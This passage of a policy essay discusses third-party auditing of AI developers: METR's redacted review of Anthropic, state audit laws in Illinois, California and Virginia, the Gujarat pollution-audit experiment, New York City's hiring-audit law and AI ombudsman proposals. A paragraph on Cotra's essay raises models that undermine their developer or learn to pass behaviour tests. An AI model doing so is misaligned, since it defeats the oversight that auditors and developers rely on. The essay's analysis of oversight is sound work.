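METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but METR acknowledged that they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details.

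The defence is partly convincing here, because a precise account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a rival do the same. But it does not justify withholding the evidence from everyone outside the company and METR, since a regulator or a congressional committee could read it in confidence. Mowshowitz urged Congress to obtain the full report. No public authority currently has a right to see the evidence that makes METR confident in its conclusions.

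Anthropic has given METR different terms for different pieces of work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it redacted nothing. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members have company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses. A reader who knows only that "METR reviewed Anthropic" cannot tell which terms applied.

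### Auditing a company against its own promises

Critics object that an auditor who compares a company with its own framework can establish only whether the company follows it. The developer with the vague framework in the earlier example would probably pass. If the framework covered all ten topics, an Illinois auditor could confirm that its executives had discussed the risks before each release, as promised. The public might take the clean report to mean that the models were safe.

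The objection is correct about the core of the Illinois audit. Cooley expects AI audits to require companies to demonstrate that their precautions work, but the Act requires the auditor to assess only compliance and internal controls. For the weights claim, an auditor would check that the company had described its security practices and followed them, without having to assess whether those practices would stop a capable thief.

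Checking whether a company follows its own rules is still worthwhile, because a company that breaks them under commercial pressure is dangerous even if the rules are modest, and outsiders would otherwise seldom find out. The section that Illinois auditors must check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor with access to private documents can compare them with the company's public statements, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's report. The Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so the comparison would expose deception more readily than poor judgement.

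An outside reviewer can test a company's reasoning as well as its consistency. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Checking only whether Anthropic had conducted the survey would not have revealed these problems.

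Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards and incentives to follow them. The auditors they propose would measure a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and would choose their own tests instead of validating the company's. Where good outside standards exist, this would answer much of the objection. Information security has several such standards, so an auditor could tell a developer that its protection of model weights is inconsistent with accepted practice even if it complies with the developer's own framework.

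No comparable standards exist for the danger that AI systems escape human control. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification is premature. In Cotra's view, companies' claims about this danger are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine its developer. Companies report good results on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may have just taught the models to pass those tests.

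Cotra therefore proposes that outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other developers could then copy methods that work. Independent scientists could help write standards, and they could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion came fairly close to this. Six weeks after the essay appeared, METR published its assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence, so the approach depends heavily on what developers allow investigators to publish.

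Even while the science is unsettled, an auditor can check who may copy a model's weights, whether staff can stop a dangerous test and whether a company's public statements match its private ones. An honest auditor would have to report that no accepted standard exists for loss of control. The Illinois law sets only the minimum contents of an audit report, so an auditor could also report that a developer had faithfully followed its framework but that the framework was dangerously weak. The developer would have to publish that opinion, subject to redactions, but would not have to change the framework.

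## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditors

Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an audit every year from 2028, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor that reports serious faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. It can try to keep the client without lying, by accepting an explanation that it ought to check or describing a serious fault as minor.

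The Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the auditor will still want next year's contract. The pressure to please the client may be greater than in ordinary accounting. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can lose one over a disagreement without much harm, but an auditor that specialises in the most advanced AI may have only five or six potential clients.

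*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade, followed by review by a second team under the same managers. The next grade up goes to a separate organisation that the audited company pays, which is how most outside audits of algorithms work today. The highest grade requires that somebody other than the audited company appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have an enforceable right of access. Auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to see documents, but the developer will still appoint them.

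Selling advice adds to an auditor's conflict of interest. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns that auditors who also act as consultants may erode public trust. Such a firm may earn more from consulting than from auditing, and may have to judge a safety system that it helped to design. Brundage and colleagues recommend restrictions on these services, a public register of conflicts of interest, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits.

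### What a lenient auditor costs

Suppose 100 developers undergo an audit and 20 of them are breaking the rules. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the auditors never accuse a company that is following the rules.

| | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rule-breakers caught | 30% | 90% |
| Rule-breakers caught | 6 | 18 |
| Developers passed | 94 | 82 |
| Rule-breakers among those passed | 14 | 2 |
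| Share of passed developers who break the rules | About 15% | About 2% |

Without an audit, a customer choosing one of these developers at random would have a 20% chance of picking a rule-breaker. The lenient audit lowers that chance only to about 15%, even though the customer now has a clean report to rely on. It also makes the industry look better, because 94% of developers pass instead of 82%.

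The customer cannot tell the two auditors apart by reading their reports. Somebody has to recheck a sample of the audited companies and compare the results, as researchers did with pollution auditors in India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside environmental audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

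Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards had largely failed. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The economists worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

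- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more than the least accurate.

#### What changed

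Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Their reports on airborne particles were especially inaccurate: they showed only 7% of factories over the limit, while the colleges' measurements showed 59%. More than half of the factories that the auditors passed must therefore have been over the limit. Auditors reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

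The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from the dirtiest factories, on which the board imposed its harshest penalties. The effect was clear for water pollution but too small to be statistically significant for air pollution. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution but stayed above the limit, so the share of readings within it hardly rose.

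Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they could not measure the separate effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when performance pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay mattered, but this comparison was not randomised. They argue that the measures support one another. For example, an auditor with a generous flat fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings.

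According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, Gujarat's board approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 but did not implement them until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor officials can choose who inspects a particular factory.

#### Could this work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Two laboratories can measure the same smoke and compare the numbers, but an AI auditor may have to judge whether a company's managers took a warning seriously, and another auditor could honestly disagree. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors with no ties to the company, and there are few in AI.

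Re-checks look easier to adopt. A second team could repeat a sample of the model tests or examine the records of who copied a model's weights. It would need the same version of the model and the same records, so the first auditor would have to preserve its evidence.

A re-check is less useful if both checkers tend to make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom* raises this problem for auditors that use AI, since an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to have the same blind spots. Let *p* be the probability that the company's own system misses a fault, *q* the probability that the AI auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between the two misses. The standard formula for the chance that both miss it is:

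*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

An auditor can be financially independent of a company and still depend on its technology, as METR did when it used an OpenAI model to analyse the intrusion into Hugging Face. The auditor's checks may then miss the same faults as the company's own. If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1% of faults. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%.

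### New York City's hiring audits

An audit requirement can also fail if companies never hire an auditor. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen or rank people for jobs and promotions. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

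The employer must have an independent auditor calculate an "impact ratio" for each racial group and gender, which is the rate at which the software selects people from that group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The audit covers only this type of bias, and only for race and gender. If a tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants, the employer could publish an audit that doesn't reveal it.

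Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 audit reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report they cite suggests that nearly all of these companies use some kind of hiring software, though the law doesn't cover all of it.

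Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's law on automated hiring tools applies to their software. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* explains that the final law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, a narrower definition than in the original proposal. An employer can conclude that its recruiters make the real decisions and publish no audit. Outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that is breaking the law. Many employers also did not record applicants' race and gender, which an auditor needs to measure bias.

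The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations. But 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog, carried a statement on the law explaining that applicants often do not know an employer has used AI to screen them. Applicants who do not know this are unlikely to complain about a missing audit.

New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, examined how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*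 (2026). The 17 violations were not proven, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few doubtful cases.

Illinois has avoided part of this problem by basing its audit duty on a company's revenue and the computing power behind its models, which a state can check more easily than how much a recruiter relies on a score. Large developers must also register every year, so the state will have a list of companies that have to be audited. It will still need someone to judge the quality of the audits.

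### Four ways to supervise auditors

Governments have tried several ways to supervise private auditors without taking over their work. In most of them, the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | Engineering colleges, by repeating measurements |
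| US company accounts | A committee of the company's board | The company | A national oversight board |
| EU notified bodies | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | A national authority |
| Audits under the EU Digital Services Act | The online platform | The platform | No dedicated supervisor |
| Regulatory markets (proposed) | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | The government, which can withdraw licences |

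#### An oversight board for accountants

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts and collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private non-profit decides who may audit companies listed on the US stock market. It also inspects samples of these audits, investigates auditors and can fine them.

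Andersen collapsed too. Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supports AI audits, cites the case in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as evidence that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, which gives auditors a strong reason to be honest. But Andersen's reputation did not stop it from approving Enron's books, and in Gujarat an auditor could win business with a reputation for leniency. Auditors have more reason to protect a reputation for accuracy if an inspector like the PCAOB regularly finds and publishes their mistakes.

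Sarbanes-Oxley also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients. But companies still paid their auditors, and Congress rejected a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly, even though three former heads of the US stock market regulator had supported it. A decade later, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

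An equivalent board for AI could start by checking whether auditors gathered enough evidence and disclosed their conflicts of interest. Overruling their judgments about loss of control would be harder, because there is no accepted standard for it.

#### Notified bodies in the EU

A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that an EU country authorises to check products such as medical devices before they go on sale. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it. Under the AI Act, notified bodies check some high-risk systems, but not general-purpose models.

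The French company PIP had a certificate from one of these bodies, TÜV Rheinland, while it filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had visited the company several times without inspecting the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the products, although they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. EU rules on medical devices now require unannounced visits. Authorising the auditor was not enough in this case because the rules demanded too little of it.

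#### Audits of online platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor cannot accept a fee that depends on the result or work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It also cannot have sold the platform related services in the year before the audit, and must agree not to do so in the year after. If the auditor finds faults, the platform has a month to explain how it will fix them or why it will not.

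The Digital Services Act does not create a body like the PCAOB to oversee these auditors. However, the European Commission also investigates the platforms itself, so it may find that an auditor approved conduct the Commission considers illegal. The Illinois attorney general could provide a similar check on audits of AI developers, but would have only a redacted audit report to work from.

#### Regulatory markets

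Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going further by creating "regulatory markets". A government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. These regulators would compete for clients, and every developer would have to hire one. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver the required results.

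Private regulators could revise their methods faster than a legislature can revise a law. But developers would still choose among them, so a lenient regulator could attract more business, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. The government would have to detect the leniency before a disaster revealed it. This is feasible where harm is frequent and measurable, as with fraud committed using chatbots, but much harder for catastrophes that have never happened, because a careless regulator and a careful one could both have a perfect record for years.

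### California licenses the auditors first

California came close to adopting a regulatory market. Early versions of the bill SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) would have let the attorney general recognise private organisations for three years at a time. These organisations would have certified AI models as safe and withdrawn certificates from models that failed to meet their requirements.

The first version of the bill would also have let a developer use its certificate as a defence if it was sued over an injury or property damage. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could try to disprove. The legislature eventually removed the protection. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, but the audit does not decide the case.

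Legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. If the certifier had been wrong, an injured person would have borne much of the loss. Removing the protection solved that problem but left developers with little reason to use the scheme, because SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an auditor.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Both laws give California's Government Operations Agency the job of supervising auditors.

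#### SB 813: recognising the experts

Under SB 813, the agency can recognise an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as an "independent verification organization" (IVO). By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the criteria for this status and develop procedures for applying for it and losing it. The law sets no date by which the agency must have recognised any IVOs, although Stan described the 2028 deadline as one for certifying the organisations themselves.

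The agency must consider whether an applicant is independent of the companies it assesses and whether it manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different IVO next time.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes to its funding that affect its independence. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but they will advise on criteria for organisations that may later assess their employers.

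#### AB 1405: registering everyone else

AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law on AI. The agency must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in the state without registering. An auditor must describe its methods and the standards it uses, but does not have to pass a test of competence. The register must state that California does not endorse anyone on it.

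The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the main rules on conflicts of interest:

- An auditor must not have a financial, business or employment relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count.
- It must not audit a system that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody may work on an audit after holding a job with the client in the previous 12 months that involved material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
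- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor could apply for a job with a developer days after giving it a favourable report. The agency can adopt further professional standards, so it could restore the waiting period without a new law.

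Licensed accountants do not have to follow these conflict rules if they comply with their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken AB 1405, it must refer the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The exemption avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, but the profession wrote its standards mainly for other kinds of work.

AB 1405 also requires the audit report to disclose important gaps in the evidence and in the auditor's access. These disclosures would help readers judge how much assurance the audit provides, but the auditor has to give the report only to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it.

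The agency may investigate an auditor when it receives a report of misconduct, and can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. The law does not require it to inspect auditors regularly or repeat any of their work, so much of the enforcement depends on complaints, as with New York City's hiring law. A developer has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor, though it might complain about a strict one. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to report leniency, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation.

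California will regulate auditors but won't require developers of advanced models to hire one, while Illinois requires audits and leaves developers to find their own auditors. The Illinois audits begin a year before California's register has to open. If California's agency recognises an IVO in time, developers could choose it for their Illinois audit, but neither state requires them to.

#### Virginia studies the question

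Virginia's HB 797 began as a bill to license IVOs through the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The legislature reduced it to a study before the governor approved it in April 2026. Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to examine whether a scheme for recognising IVOs is feasible, what it would cost, and whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. The commission had until 1 November 2026 and a budget of $25,000 to complete the study. Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

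### Public or private auditors?

The simplest way to end the conflict of interest would be for public employees to audit developers. They would not depend on developers for future business, and the legislature could give them a right to documents that does not depend on a contract. Similar independence meant that New York's Comptroller did not need the city's approval to publish a damaging report on how the city enforced its own law.

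Supporters of private auditors reply that public bodies are too slow and cannot attract the necessary experts. Recent experience lends this some support. New York State's AI office took about nine months to announce its first full-time employee, whereas METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face intrusion about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Private organisations can usually offer higher salaries and change their methods without waiting for a legislature or a budget.

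Public status does not guarantee a careful check either. The city department and the Comptroller's office are both public bodies, but the department found one possible violation among 32 employers and the Comptroller's office found 17. The Comptroller was independent of the department and had set out to test its work. A private auditor can also be in that position if the company it audits does not control its appointment.

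The argument from speed and skill is persuasive about who should examine the models and question the engineers, but much weaker about who should appoint and pay these auditors, because an official can assign an auditor from a list without understanding a model's internal workings. Gujarat divided the work this way. Private firms took the measurements, but the factories no longer controlled which firm came or what it earned.

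A state could adapt this to AI by appointing the auditors itself and paying them from a fee on large developers. New York already charges these developers for the cost of its AI office, though not for audits. With too few auditors for a lottery, officials could choose among those with no conflict of interest and change the auditor every few years. A developer should be able to object to an auditor because of poor security or ties to a competitor, but not because of a reputation for being strict.

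Developers might be less open with an auditor they had not chosen than OpenAI and Anthropic were with METR. A state that appointed the auditors would therefore have to give them a firm right to documents, interviews and tests, which would go further than the Illinois law. It would also need its own small technical team to repeat part of each audit, because an auditor with no fear of losing the client could still do careless work.

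## Ombudsmen and complaints from people harmed

An auditor's finding that an AI company broke its promises does not compensate a customer who lost money by following a chatbot's advice. The customer could sue, but a lawyer may cost more than the loss. In some fields, customers can complain to an ombudsman for free.

### Two kinds of ombudsman

A public ombudsman investigates complaints from people who say a public body treated them unfairly, took too long or never replied. The ombudsman reads the body's files, questions its officials and decides whether it committed "maladministration", which roughly means doing its job badly. The ombudsman can then recommend a remedy but usually cannot order one. If a benefits agency used AI to look for fraud and wrongly accused someone, the ombudsman could investigate the agency, but usually not the company that sold it the software.

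An industry scheme handles complaints against companies, and some schemes can bind them. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up, covers banks, insurers, lenders and other financial firms. A complaint goes through up to four steps:

1. The customer complains to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to reply.
2. If the reply is late or unsatisfactory, the customer can go to the Service. An investigator looks at both sides' evidence and suggests an outcome.
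3. Either side can reject the suggestion and ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, taking account of the law, regulators' rules and good practice in the industry.
4. If the customer accepts the decision, the firm must comply. A customer who rejects it can still go to court.

The Service received more than 300,000 complaints in the year to March 2025, many about commissions on car loans, and it upheld roughly a third of the complaints it resolved. It could award up to £445,000 for complaints about recent conduct that it received in the following year, and this limit rises with inflation. Firms fund the Service through a levy and a fee for most cases, which they owe even if they win. This funding threatens independence less than the fees companies pay their auditors, because a bank cannot switch to a more lenient ombudsman.

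| | Public ombudsman | Binding industry scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Whom people can complain about | Public bodies | Companies the scheme covers |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The companies |
| Usual outcome of a successful complaint | A recommendation | An order to pay or put things right, up to a limit |
| What happens if the other side refuses | Publicity and pressure from parliament | The customer can enforce the decision in court |
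| Does it cover AI developers? | Usually not | Only if the developer also sells a service the scheme covers |

### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Each existing ombudsman covers a particular field, so a person harmed by AI in a field without one may have nobody to complain to. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) therefore proposed that the British government pilot an "AI ombudsman" for areas without a formal way to resolve disputes. The briefing also named areas where regulation was patchy or absent, including recruitment, education, policing, benefits and retail.

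The new ombudsman would help people resolve complaints, refer them to a regulator when it could not, and tell the government what kinds of harm people were reporting. A single office could consider a complaint under several areas of law at once, whereas regulators tend to look only at their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute also pointed out that the government planned to give companies an advice service and a "sandbox" for trying out products under supervision, but planned no equivalent help for people harmed by those products.

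The institute proposed giving the ombudsman "a mandate to represent the individual", which would be hard to combine with binding decisions. The Financial Ombudsman Service does not represent customers, and if it did, a bank could fairly object to being judged by the other side's advocate. An AI ombudsman with power to order compensation would have to be impartial, so somebody else would have to argue for the complainant. Consumer groups and trade unions could do this, and the same briefing recommended funding them.

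The briefing also suggested linking the ombudsman to a "backstop regulator", which would enforce the government's AI principles in areas that no other regulator covered properly. The ombudsman could then settle individual disputes and report signs of wider problems to the regulator, which could act on them.

A scheme could also be defined by the type of company it covers. Australia's competition regulator recommended an ombudsman for disputes with digital platforms in 2019, and consumer groups there have kept pressing for one. This approach avoids arguments about whether AI caused a particular problem, but it would not cover an employer or landlord that uses AI but is not a digital platform.

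No country appears to have created a dedicated AI ombudsman. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to a national market surveillance authority and gives them a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems. The authority can investigate the company, but the Act does not make it responsible for compensating the person who complained. The explanation may help someone build a legal case, though the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

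A complaints scheme, like New York City's hiring law, is of little use to people who do not know that AI affected them. The city of Pittsburgh began using software to predict crime in February 2017, and residents learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers. A duty to tell people about the use of AI must therefore come before a new ombudsman, or at least alongside one.

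### One customer loses €2,000

Suppose an insurer in a European country with a scheme like Britain's runs a chatbot on another company's general-purpose model. A customer asks whether her travel insurance will pay if she cancels a holiday because her father is ill. The chatbot tells her it will. She cancels and loses €2,000, and the insurer rejects her claim because the policy excludes illnesses that relatives already had when she bought it.

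The insurer would have to answer the complaint, since it sold the policy and offered the chatbot as a source of information about it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct rules were elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

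The ombudsman would need the record of the conversation, the policy and proof of what the customer paid. The insurer should have the record, but if it has deleted the conversation and the customer has a screenshot, the ombudsman can reasonably believe her. Nobody has to find out why the model gave a wrong answer, so the complaint is much easier to prove than a developer's negligence would be in court.

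It is harder to decide what the customer would have done if the chatbot had answered correctly. If she would have gone on the holiday, the wrong advice cost her €2,000, and the insurer should pay that amount. If she would have stayed with her father anyway, she would have lost the money even with correct advice, and the ombudsman might award a smaller sum for distress and inconvenience. In either case, the ombudsman could also recommend that the insurer correct the chatbot before it misleads anyone else.

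The model's developer would probably never hear of the complaint. It has no contract with the customer and does not belong to the scheme, so the ombudsman could not order it to pay or even answer questions. The insurer could try to recover the €2,000 from the developer, but whether it succeeded would depend on their contract. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that market pressure may push financial risk onto smaller companies at the end of the supply chain. An insurer that accepted the developer's standard terms may have agreed to bear such losses itself.

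This is fair if the insurer caused the error, for instance by giving the chatbot an old version of the policy, but less fair if the model misread the correct text. The customer gets the same remedy either way, but the developer has no financial reason to fix the model unless the insurer complains or changes supplier.

She would be worse off if she had asked the developer's own chatbot. She would be dealing with the developer directly, but it probably wouldn't belong to an ombudsman scheme, so she might have to sue for €2,000. A legislature could solve this by requiring developers that sell chatbots to the public to join a scheme, as Britain requires banks to do. The scheme would still have to decide how much a person may reasonably rely on a general chatbot unconnected to her insurer.

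### Ten thousand customers lose €20

In a second invented case, an online shop uses an assistant built on another company's model to handle refunds. The assistant miscounts the days since delivery and tells 10,000 customers they are too late to return their goods. Each loses €20, so the shop wrongly keeps €200,000.

If an AI ombudsman covers the shop and 1% of the customers complain, the shop repays 100 people a total of €2,000 and keeps €198,000. If the scheme charged the shop €600 per case, it would also pay €60,000 in fees. This would give the shop a strong reason to settle quickly with anyone who complained, but paying the fees would still be cheaper than looking for the other 9,900 customers.

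A single complaint may look like an isolated mistake. To find the pattern, the ombudsman would need the shop's delivery dates, its refund rules and the assistant's decisions for all customers over several months. No customer could obtain these, so the ombudsman would need the power to demand records beyond those of the individual complaint.

The shop should identify everyone affected from its own records and refund them automatically. Asking people to fill in a form for €20 would leave most of the money with the shop. A scheme that can decide only individual complaints could not order automatic refunds for everyone, but it could refer the pattern to a regulator. In British financial services, the ombudsman decides individual cases, while the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can require firms to review past business and compensate customers who never complained.

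The developer is easier to reach here than in the insurance case, though still only indirectly. If the model tends to miscount days, other shops that use it may be making the same mistake. Each shop hears only from its own customers, and an ombudsman that covers a single industry sees only complaints from that industry. An AI ombudsman could ask every company which model it used, notice that many complaints involved the same one, and alert the developer and its regulator.

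But the regulator might have no power to act. The European AI Office can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but €200,000 in unpaid refunds would hardly count as one. The Office could also check whether the developer had told the shop enough about the model's limits. If the developer had warned its customers not to rely on the model for arithmetic with dates, the shop would be the only company at fault.

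### The European Ombudsman and the AI regulator

An ombudsman can also investigate the regulator that is supposed to control AI companies. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho since 2025, handles complaints about EU institutions, including the European Commission, which contains the AI Office. Someone who used the AI Office's complaint tool and never got a reply could complain to her. Failure to reply is already a common subject of the Ombudsman's inquiries, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

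#### Who writes the AI standards

Anjinho's most detailed AI case concerns the technical standards for high-risk systems under the AI Act. The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission approves one of these "harmonised standards", a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that such standards are part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

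Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the committee drafting the standards. It objected that the public could not see the names of the committee's members, the interests they represented or the minutes of their meetings. The group had already asked the Commission for the minutes and the experts' affiliations. In August 2025 the Commission replied that it had no document listing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly.

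Anjinho opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and listed the documents her staff wanted to inspect, including the names and affiliations of the committee's members. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how they produce it. She wrote that this position was hard to reconcile with court rulings that require the Commission to monitor their work in detail.

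The European Commission replied that the statement was incomplete, because the Commission had also mentioned its power to review finished standards and refuse to endorse them. It accepted that it had a duty to monitor in detail. Seven of its officials, five of them from the AI Office, observed the committee but could not vote and did not draft standards. About a dozen officials had also reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025.

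The Commission gave Anjinho's office documents, including material it had obtained from the standards organisations. An ombudsman can therefore make an institution look for information that a member of the public has failed to get. But the office must keep confidential documents to itself, so it may learn who sits on the committee and still be unable to tell the group that complained.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided that the answers on transparency were still insufficient. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked Commission staff to meet the inquiry team and explain whether they had legal means to make the standards organisations more open. Courts had established a public interest in seeing finished standards but had not decided whether it extended to minutes and lists of participants.

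The decision came on 25 November 2026, sixteen months after the complaint. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations to account, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve more civil society groups. But she suggested several ways the Commission could encourage more transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) mentions this request in its headline but not the favourable finding.

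The Commission had to explain its conduct in writing to the European Ombudsman, who could question it, and the public can read much of the exchange. The companies whose influence prompted the complaint did not have to answer questions, because the Ombudsman has no authority over them or over the standards organisations. The group that complained still has no right to the minutes.

#### Energy, conflicts of interest and slow complaints

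A second inquiry dealt more directly with developers of general-purpose models. According to The Brussels Times, it examined possible gaps between the AI Act and the related code of practice, including in how developers report energy consumption. If the code requires less than the Act, a developer could follow the code and still leave out information that the Act was meant to produce. Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

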